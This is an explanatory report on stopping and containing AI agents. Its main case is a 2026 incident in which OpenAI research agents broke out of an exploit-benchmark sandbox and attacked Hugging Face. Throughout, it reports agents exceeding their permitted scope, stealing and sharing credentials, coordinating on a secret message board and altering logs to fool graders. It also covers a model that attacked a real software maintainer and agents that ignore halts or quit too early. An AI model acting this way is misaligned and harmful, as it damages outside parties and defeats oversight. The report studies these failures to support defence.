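More tasks may be impossible than the 22% that had never been solved. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the assigned flaw, according to Wijk and colleagues. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models had already produced correct answers to some tasks that had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's scorer could not have caught this because it did not check how an agent obtained its answer.

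Impossible tasks are where a safe exit matters most. On a solvable task, the agent may finish before it tries anything forbidden. On an impossible one, the run can end only if the agent escapes, stops safely or is stopped by a monitor. If the chances of these on each attempt are e, g and d, and there is no limit on attempts, Bouke's model gives the probability of an eventual escape as

e ÷ (e + g + d)

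Suppose e is 0.1% and no monitor is running. An agent that never gives up is certain to escape eventually. If it has a 0.4% chance of stopping safely on each attempt, the probability of escape falls to 20%, and with a 1.9% chance it falls to 5%. The formula assumes these chances stay constant, which is probably too optimistic, because the July agents turned to more forbidden methods the longer they worked.

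Bouke also audited 22 reports of agents that exceeded their permitted scope. In six, the task could not be completed within that scope, and in 13, the agent continued when it could have stopped. Five reports did not cover stopping.

### Agents that declined, and one that waited for "GO"

A few agents saw what was happening on the message board and left. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." More often, agents ruled out a particular action on ethical grounds while the attack continued. One agent obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key for that, but kept investigating with stolen credentials. Another agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hacked system to request access. A different agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

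Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI describes an agent that came closer to stopping. It planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its instructions covered only the assigned target. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

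The agent was right to doubt and to wait for permission, but wrong to accept it from an agent that had no authority to give it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, the agents began signing messages cryptographically to show who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

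Signatures could not have solved the problem, because they prove only who sent a message. To check whether the sender may approve an action, an agent needs a list of who can authorise which actions, and the organisation must keep it where no agent can edit it.

### Why no agent alerted a human

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried or considered alerting people to the misconduct. The search returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine, and no agent went through with it. The search may have missed some cases, but even ten times as many genuine ones would be less than 5% of the transcripts.

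The agents had mundane reasons for not reporting what they found. One noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach but saw no user to notify, and did not look for another route. Some treated the board as the authority. For example, an agent that found a private key in a log called for urgent containment but addressed the call to the other agents.

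That last case is mildly encouraging, because the agent raised an alarm through the channel it had. An organisation can provide a better channel, such as a "report" command whose messages go to the person on call and cannot be read or blocked by other agents. A report should never lower the agent's score, and the agent's instructions should say that reporting is part of every task and list what to report, including misconduct by other agents.

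Agents may still ignore the command unless they practise using it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents an advisory warning when they connected to a server. In 100 trials across five models, no agent passed the warning on to its operator.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

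There is good evidence that giving agents a way to stop reduces cheating. Bouke describes ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Allowing agents to abort and flag the task for a person cut cheating from 54% to 9%. However, the benchmark did not record aborts separately, so it is unclear how many of the runs without cheating were honest stops and how many were ordinary failures.

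The agent's command for abandoning a task also has to work, so teams should test it before each large evaluation. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's system only after that command had failed.

An agent rewarded for safe stops could hack the reward by declaring every hard task broken. OpenAI's graders reward agents only for correctly identifying broken tasks, but for many of the 198 unsolved tasks nobody knows the correct answer. It would be safer to train on tasks whose status is certain. Two benchmarks in Bouke's review suggest how to make them. FeasiGen removes a tool that the task requires, then measures how often the agent continues anyway. AgentAbstain pairs each situation in which the agent should act with a similar one in which it should not.

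OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task after they come across new tools, exposed credentials or persuasive peers. It has not yet published results that isolate the effect of this training. Anthropic's tests suggest that large improvements are possible. In simulated tasks with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 often tried to cross the boundary, but Mythos 5.1 never did.

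The easiest remedy was already in OpenAI's public products. In a later OpenAI test, their system prompt (standing instructions) and harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary. OpenAI gives no counts, and it attributes the drop to ChatGPT's harness in one passage of its technical report and to the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another.

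Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when tens of thousands of agents run at once. About 700 agents joined the July attack. If the reduction had applied evenly, about seven would still have joined, and it took only one to find and share the Hugging Face credentials.

### Whether a running agent obeys a halt

Munirathinam also tested what an agent does when it is told to stop partway through a task. The agent had to check a server's health by looking at its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operator had halted the work. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

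GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of the 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the task. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the output. When it was in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials and then continued.

| Test | Who stopped |
|---|---|
| Notice on connecting that automated access is prohibited | GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in 55% to 75% of trials. Llama-3.3-70B mostly ignored it |
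| Halt during the task | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never. Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80% of trials |
| Halt enforced by the harness | Six models, in all 120 trials |

Agents that were only asked to stop did so 23% of the time on the task used for the enforcement test. The harness stopped the agent every time because it ended the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared, regardless of what the model would have done next.

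These models are old and the samples are small. A model that never stopped in 40 trials could still have a true stopping rate as high as 7%. Newer models may do much better, but the difference between Gemini and the two OpenAI models is a good reason to test each new model before relying on its cooperation. The organisation should always send its stop command to the harness, and message the agent as a courtesy.

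An agent can also have a good reason to ignore a halt. A halt notice at the end of a command's output looks to the agent like an instruction planted by an outsider, and the 2025 Model Spec gives such text no authority. OpenAI's new training teaches agents to be distrustful, which could make them even less willing to obey a genuine halt that arrives through an unusual channel.

An agent should treat unverified orders to stop differently from unverified orders to proceed. If it cannot verify an order to stop, it should pause and ask through an official channel, because a false pause usually wastes only a little time. If it cannot verify an order to proceed, it should stay paused. An attacker could send false stop orders to interrupt legitimate work, so a person should investigate repeated ones.

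### Agents that judge correctly and carry on

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were making no progress on their task, unlike those in the halt experiment, which could finish theirs. The agents answered questions that each required two facts, using a search tool and a budget of eight actions. In some trials, the tool returned paragraphs about something else without reporting an error.

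When the researchers asked about each result on a separate copy of the conversation, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them by itself. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

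Zhang and colleagues then measured whether the evidence affected when agents stopped. At the same step in the task, they took how often an agent answered after judging every result useless and subtracted how often it answered after judging an earlier result useful. A positive difference means that a long run of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop, while zero means that stopping depends only on how many steps the agent has taken.

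| | Difference for the four open models |
|---|---|
| No help | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Prompt tells the agent to answer after five useless results in a row | −0.31 to +0.09 |
| Harness enforces the same rule | +0.33 to +0.37 |

Telling the smaller models their budget made them answer, but mostly on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and did no better. The enforced rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's overall success from 50% to 60%. Most of the models in the study were small, and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 5, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

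Research agents show a related weakness. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs on 100 tasks based on published science, using eight combinations of model and harness. In all eight, agents failed to check their output against their findings or to question whether their approach was sound. An AI judge did most of the labelling, and the researchers are less confident about these failures of reflection than about failures that leave a trace in a file. Still, an agent that never questions its approach is unlikely to notice a reason to stop.

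An incident at the UK's AISI in July 2026 showed the same gap between judgement and conduct, with much more at stake. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

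*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how AISI later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. When AISI asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful. Ignorance therefore cannot fully explain the attacks, and a clearer description of the target would not have been an adequate safeguard. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave when they believe the work is real.

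### Agents that quit too early

An agent that stops at every difficulty is safe but nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues produced this failure by adding one sentence to the prompt, which told agents they could also answer from their own knowledge. Qwen3-8B then began to give up before it had any evidence. On questions where the search tool would have started working again after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

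Agents can also be too cautious about authority. In one of Munirathinam's tests, the system prompt told the agent that the server's owner had authorised a harmless check, while a notice on the server prohibited automated access. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, which was arguably correct. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all five. However, no agent withdrew in the 176 trials where the notice only asked them to limit their activity or gave a warning.

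Most safety evaluations cannot distinguish an agent that was right to stop from one that stopped too early. Of the 102 that Bouke examined, 87 recorded whether the agent broke a boundary or a specification, 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 did both. In 79, running out of budget counted as failure. Some newer benchmarks make finer distinctions. One records whether the agent stopped on time, late or not at all in search, shopping and computer-terminal tasks. Another, HopRefusalBench, gives an exhausted budget its own category.

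A laboratory can run a simple test of whether an agent stops when it should by giving it equal numbers of solvable and impossible tasks. Suppose the agent abandons 90 of 100 impossible tasks but also 30 of 100 solvable ones. The first number alone would make the agent look excellent and hide the useful work it failed to do. The laboratory should publish both numbers and repeat the test after any training that rewards stopping.

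### Judgement or fixed rules

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Before You Act* for putting the rules inside the agent's reasoning. Before every consequential action, their agent consults rules for the whole organisation, the workflow, its own role and the current situation, then proceeds, changes its plan or escalates to a person. They compare the agent to employees who have absorbed their employer's rules and follow them even when nobody is watching, and argue that this approach produces more consistent compliance than outside enforcement.

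The best argument for relying on the agent's judgement is that fixed rules cover only what somebody foresaw. An agent that reads its own output is well placed to notice something like the chemistry group's toxic ranking.

But Bandara and colleagues concede that a model may decide the same case differently on different occasions, does not retain the rules between sessions, and can be manipulated with planted text. The comparison with employees also holds only if an agent acts on what it concludes, which the search agents and Mythos 5 often failed to do. Fixed rules avoid that problem. In a study of 1,800 runs that Bouke summarises, agents caused effects outside their boundary only when a weakened constraint coincided with a real opportunity, and the effects disappeared when the researchers restored the constraint.

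An agent can also judge a danger correctly but respond badly. OpenAI reports that during the July attack, some agents took destructive actions to stop others from transferring private data. Their aim was good, but an agent that takes destructive actions on its own authority creates a new problem for the people containing the incident.

An agent should therefore be able to use its own judgement to add a stop, but never to remove one. It may refuse, pause or report whenever it sees a danger, even if no rule requires it. It must not lift a pause, act against other agents or decide that a boundary doesn't apply.

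An organisation can also use the agent's judgement but leave the decision to stop to the harness, as Zhang and colleagues did when their harness acted on the agent's own verdicts. In the chemistry group's run, after the blocked download at 01:15, the harness could prompt a separate copy of the model to judge whether the task permitted that site. If the copy judged that it didn't, the harness would pause the run without consulting the working agent. At 03:50, the harness could have the copy check whether the new file matched the group's written description of a hazardous result.

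This will not catch everything, because Mythos 5 often but not always recognised the harm, and a copy of the model may miss the same things as the agent. A "yes" should therefore never cancel an alarm from the network filter or another monitor. The group also has to keep the answers out of training so that the model does not learn to answer "yes".

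## Halting safely, notifying others and restarting

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Its files, accounts, messages and stolen passwords remain after the run ends, and other agents can find them. An organisation therefore needs both a command that stops the run and a procedure for the hours and weeks after a trigger.

### Seven steps after a trigger

After a serious boundary violation, responders should start these steps in this order:

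1. Stop the run, its subagents and every other run that can reach the same servers.
2. Cut network access at a point the agents do not control, in case the stop command missed some of them.
3. Revoke the agents' credentials, any others they could have read, and any key that can issue new ones.
4. Save the logs, the messages and the state of the model in storage that neither the agents nor the research team can edit.
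5. Search for effects outside the sandbox, such as new accounts, altered files, data sent elsewhere and programs still running on other people's machines.
6. Restrict access to the model's weights, so that nobody starts it again in another project.
7. Tell the people whose systems or data the agents touched.

The first three steps limit the damage and take minutes, so the engineer on call should be able to do them without asking for permission. The search can take weeks. Notification comes last only because responders have to know whom to warn. If they find an outsider's password early in the search, they should warn its owner immediately.

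Smaller violations need a more limited response. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, recommend a plan that restricts suspicious agents' access and shuts them down only if necessary. If an agent has used an unapproved message channel once, it may be enough to pause the run, close the channel and save the log.

### Saving evidence while stopping the damage

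Ending a process is the surest way to stop it, but this erases the process's memory, which might have shown where the agent had been. Freezing the machine preserves that memory. If freezing takes several minutes and the agent is inside somebody else's system, the responder should end the process anyway, because losing evidence is less serious than further damage to an outsider.

OpenAI faced a similar conflict over credentials and attack files that its agents stored on the public internet between 9 and 13 July, using somebody's account at an outside storage service. Leaving the files online would have kept the credentials exposed, but deleting the files would have destroyed evidence, so OpenAI set out to preserve them and then remove them. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials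 after its own breach. This was one of the first signs that both companies were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them first, it might have taken much longer to learn whom to warn.

Deleting a model's weights would prevent that model from escaping again, but investigators could then never rerun it to find out why it misbehaved. OpenAI kept the research model that led the attack, but encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

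Responders also need to consider who might read a warning, and a telephone call is safer than a message on a platform that agents may be able to access. From 11 July the agents had working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they might have seen a warning sent there.

### What agents leave for other agents

On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material and code for making administrator credentials that earlier agents had left on the package server. The new agents used them to regain administrator access and could have made more credentials whenever they needed them. Shutting down the model that attacked Hugging Face would not have prevented this, nor would revoking one stolen password.

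OpenAI's technical report describes several other leftovers.

| What agents left | Danger after a halt | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and code on the package server | Other agents could make themselves administrators | Blocked access to the server, then removed it from the research environment |
| 22 administrator accounts | Anyone with the credentials could return | Removed the accounts |
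| 311 storage areas used for messages | New agents could learn how to get out | Disabled them |
| A substitute for a trusted software image | A test machine could run it automatically | Investigated, and found no evidence that any machine had run it |
| Load balancers, which direct internet traffic to servers | Outsiders might reach internal systems | Blocked the creation of new ones open to the internet |

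Responders should search back to the earliest known violation, and further if they find an older one, because a search of only the days around the alert will miss anything agents left behind earlier. Agents first wrote a file of their own to the package server on 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. On 26 May, in work unrelated to the later attack, agents used exposed passwords to set up an internet relay on Hugging Face's public platform.

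### OpenAI's containment from 20 July

On 20 July, the day after responders began stopping ExploitGym runs, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running, cleared the agents' accounts and message stores, and initially cut off all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. It removed the footholds it knew about and began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster. Rebuilding was sensible because an intruder with administrator access can change things that nobody thinks to check.

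Stopping the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference on the main research model and on models derived from it. On 29 July it also shut down a saved version from the same family that received little traffic.

OpenAI therefore stopped the test several days before it fully stopped the model. But the model had learned its habits in training, so another job with tools and a shared server might have brought out the same behaviour. When the model itself may be the cause, it is better on the first day to pause every job that uses it, and then let unrelated work resume.

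The dates of 23 and 25 July are also hard to reconcile. If all the work had stopped on the 23rd, nothing should have been left to stop on the 25th. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. The first report may have left out some kinds of work, or it may have been wrong.

The copy that turned up on 29 July suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where the model was. A search for active jobs can easily miss a copy that hardly anybody uses. A register of every saved version and derived model would help. Encrypting the weights would also help, because withdrawing the key would prevent anyone from loading another copy, although staff would still have to find the copies already running.

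OpenAI's account mentions no further intrusions between 20 and 29 July, so these delays may have done no harm. With outbound access cut, a forgotten copy could do much less, which is a good reason to cut the network before locating every copy.

OpenAI notified others gradually too. By 28 July, eight days after telling Hugging Face, it had identified four accounts on four other services that agents had used during the attack, plus a few from other evaluations, and was still contacting the services' owners.

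### Legal duties to report

A developer may also have to tell the authorities. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its final form in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI binds the companies that sign it.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA database of AI laws, 2025) and *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) require the same information but set different deadlines. The EU code requires much more detail, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

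| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Covered by the severity scale |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
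| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action and root cause |

New York's rule is stricter about when the reporting period starts, because a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. If the July intrusion had been reportable under both state laws, and both periods had started on 20 July, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI announced the incident before either deadline. It also told law enforcement and other authorities, according to a spokesperson quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

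No deadline helps while the developer is unaware of the incident. Agents broke into Hugging Face nine days before OpenAI connected them with the breach, and the deadline would start even later at a company with weaker monitoring.

Both states keep individual reports confidential and will produce anonymised annual summaries. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.

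These laws apply to developers of the largest models. The chemistry group would not have to file a report under them just for running another company's agent, though it might have duties under laboratory safety rules.

### Whether an unreleased research model counts

Both state laws can cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes the July research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its technical report gives no figure for training compute, so outsiders cannot confirm that the model exceeds this threshold.

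It is less clear whether the intrusion was a "critical safety incident". California's definition, which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats, has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
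- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody is known to have been hurt in July, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. KQED overlooks this category when it reports that the law covers only incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so KQED also goes too far in reporting that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

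Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, agree that the exclusion arguably does not apply, but find the other conditions doubtful. They wrote in July, when the public could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's August report shows that some agents had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the grader would not notice the cheating. Mission Local reports that METR also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

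This evidence strengthens the case that the agents used deception. But they targeted automated graders, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. A court might decide that a grader is not part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the July harm was limited and most improvements in a model's abilities add some risk. OpenAI has since called the incident a warning shot about loss of control, which makes it easier to argue that the condition was met. A duty to report is now more plausible than it looked in July, but still far from certain. A developer in doubt can report anyway through the confidential portal, also open to the public, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

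The EU code is less likely to cover the research model. The code is based on the EU's AI Act, which mainly regulates models placed on the European market and exempts research and testing before that point. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also warns that Europe's rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. The code is more likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol because it is a commercial product, but in July it was also running in an internal test.

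Another duty covers unreleased models more directly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong. New York will require the same. Arnold and Llerena point out that when duties like this set no minimum standards for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it less rigorously or skip it.

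In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the July intrusion, without requiring proof of deception, but not a secret message board inside OpenAI's own network. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of unexpected events and safety failures even when they cause no harm. They suggest companies could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards, so that paperwork does not slow the response.

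### Telling governments before an incident

Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should also warn their home governments about dangerous capabilities before any incident. Developers would rapidly disclose any potentially catastrophic risk created or increased by capabilities gained through AI-accelerated research. The proposal explicitly includes risks from agents used only inside the company.

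Clymer and colleagues argue that governments need time to prepare. When they wrote, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release. If AI made research much faster, a company could have a dangerous internal model before any official knew it existed. They want disclosure to be in place by the time agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from only a handful of people. To avoid relying entirely on company reports, governments could continually test internal models and interview technical staff. Governments might also need new legal powers to intervene.

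The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants and is deliberately general. It says "rapidly" without setting a deadline, and it depends on whether a new capability came from AI-accelerated research, which a company may not be able to distinguish from the effect of a larger budget. Dropping that condition would be simpler, since a dangerous capability is just as dangerous whatever produced it. An organisation could adopt its own version by promising to tell its government within, say, three days when it can no longer rule out that an internal model has crossed a capability threshold.

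### What should permit a restart

Arnold and Llerena also want to know how and when OpenAI intends to restart the models involved, and with what safeguards. Neither state law requires a developer to report this, so the organisation's own stopping rule has to set the conditions for restarting.

The team should first establish how the agent crossed the boundary and why it tried. If nobody can explain the agent's behaviour, any further run should take place where a repeat would be harmless.

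The team then has to give the fix a test that it could fail. One method is to recreate the original conditions in an isolated copy of the environment, confirm that the model still misbehaves there, and repeat the test with the fix added. If the model behaves well even without the fix, good behavior with the fix is very little evidence that it works. Testers should also look for routes to the same behavior that the agent did not use the first time.

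The person who approves the restart should be outside the team that wants the result and should not be the engineer who made the repair. In its August summary, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart. The approver should also check which saved state the team plans to use. After a boundary violation, the latest state may contain stolen credentials or a half-finished plan, so the run should restart from a state saved before the violation.

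The first run should be small, but a small run can miss rare behaviour. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find a new way out. The chance that a trial with 300 agents includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

With 3,000 agents the chance is about 95%. An organisation can therefore restart in stages, perhaps with 300 agents, then 3,000, then the full number, and have staff review the agents' actions before each increase. The trial agents need to work for as long as the real ones will, because the July agents became riskier over time.

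OpenAI came much closer to this after 20 July than on 7 July, when it restarted after a partial repair. It now approves each workload separately, restricts its environment, network access and prompts, and requires monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations. By 26 August some research workloads were slowly resuming, while others still needed upgrades.

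Separate approval is slow, and reviewers who face hundreds of requests may start to approve them without careful review. An organisation can reduce the number of requests by approving a standard environment once and reviewing only the workloads that differ from it.

A more serious weakness is that a reviewer who looks at one workload at a time can miss what several do together. The July agents, for example, came from separate runs and made contact through the shared package server. Before approving a workload, the reviewer should therefore list every service it shares with workloads already running, and test whether agents can use any of these services to leave each other messages.

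## Pausing a whole training programme

Restarting one workload at a time works when the fault is in that workload or its environment. Suppose the chemistry group's agent tried the blocked download because the list of permitted sites was too short. The group can correct the list and restart the agent. But if the company that trained the agent rewarded it for getting around obstacles, every group using the agent has the same problem, and only that company can fix it.

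### When stopping one run is not enough

Anthropic met both situations in early 2026. In February, during reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also piling up caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic took that run back three days, to a state saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments responsible. (An environment is a practice task together with its tools and grader.)

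By April the problem was in the environments that all the runs shared, so rolling back one run would have left the next to learn from the same faulty tasks. Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repair.

Anthropic later tested how much harm bad training environments can do by training a model on 80 environments that previous models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the researchers deliberately picked the worst environments, the experiment cannot show how much ordinary training contributed to the July break-ins. It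 does show that a fault in training can produce the behaviour a stopping rule is meant to catch, and halting one run at a time would not remove that fault.

A sudden capability can also call for a wider pause if it makes every sandbox in the company less trustworthy. In ordinary cases, a workable trigger would be the same serious misconduct in two runs that use the same training method on different tasks. The message boards that agents built in May would probably have met this condition.

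### The pauses of 2026

The table is based on the companies' own statements. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | Hugging Face intrusion | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Not specified | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
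| OpenAI, largest planned run | The intrusion and early evidence about Astra | A large reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August, start date unpublished | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, Astra | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August | Each workload resumes when it meets the standard |
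| Anthropic, cyber tests | Break-ins disclosed on 30 July | Outside tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Customers' use of released models | Until some time in August | New safeguards, which outside testers also had to adopt |
| Anthropic, reinforcement learning | The same break-ins | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A new classifier, or a manual review |
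| Anthropic, pretraining | No incident | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Other research and development | At least six weeks, from November to January | Progress that satisfies Anthropic |

OpenAI's first step was broader than its two-week pause. Right after the intrusion, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code. The two-week pause had probably begun by 30 July, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman's remark that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

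On 18 August OpenAI said it would delay its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It started the run ten days later. On 1 September it said it had done so because the new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The statement of 1 September includes evidence of alignment, but OpenAI does not connect it with the restart. In a test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging about Astra, but the restarted run was for future versions, and more reinforcement learning can change how a model behaves. The case for restarting would have been stronger with results from the smaller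 runs, which were the stated purpose of the hold.

After a few days of test results, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused work that did not meet its new controls. Expert testers later found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical. It moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, which is the right order because a pause should not delay the research meant to end it.

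Anthropic also lifted its summer pauses in stages. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were awaiting human review and others an updated classifier.

### The November delay and the 14-day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pretraining delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that companies now need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The delay gives Anthropic time to improve the alignment of its next model and the security of the weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

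Amodei may extend Anthropic's six-week delay for its latest frontier model "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Separately, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards can catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause affects customers but does not stop Anthropic from using such models itself.

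After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it internally for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research with the new model can start at once. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days.

### Which pauses followed a rule

Of the six pauses in the table, only the Astra pause clearly followed a rule written in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. The framework's halt clause covers all further development of a Critical model, but OpenAI stopped only part of the work. It could defend this by saying that in August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. The trigger and the action were set beforehand, but when OpenAI announced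 the controls that would end the pause, it was still implementing them.

The two-week pause and the hold on the largest run look discretionary. OpenAI said the events called for an approach that went beyond the framework. No published rule required Anthropic to stop its cyber tests or its riskier training either. The November delay followed a recent decision to hold the next generation of models to a higher standard, but there is no published measure of that standard.

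A discretionary pause can still be a good one. Anthropic's leaders could respond to the July break-ins even though no written rule covered a contractor's misconfigured test. Discretion is weaker when deciding when to resume, because the people who chose to pause also judge whether they have done enough, and a delayed product makes it easy for them to find the progress satisfactory.

Anthropic had already used a better approach that April, when it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic could treat the January decision the same way by publishing its criteria now and asking someone outside the pretraining team to check them.

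The 14-day wait is closer to a proper stopping rule than any of the pauses, because it sets a trigger, an action and a duration before the model exists. Its weak point is the phrase "advances the frontier", which Anthropic will have to interpret for each new model.

### How much time the measures buy

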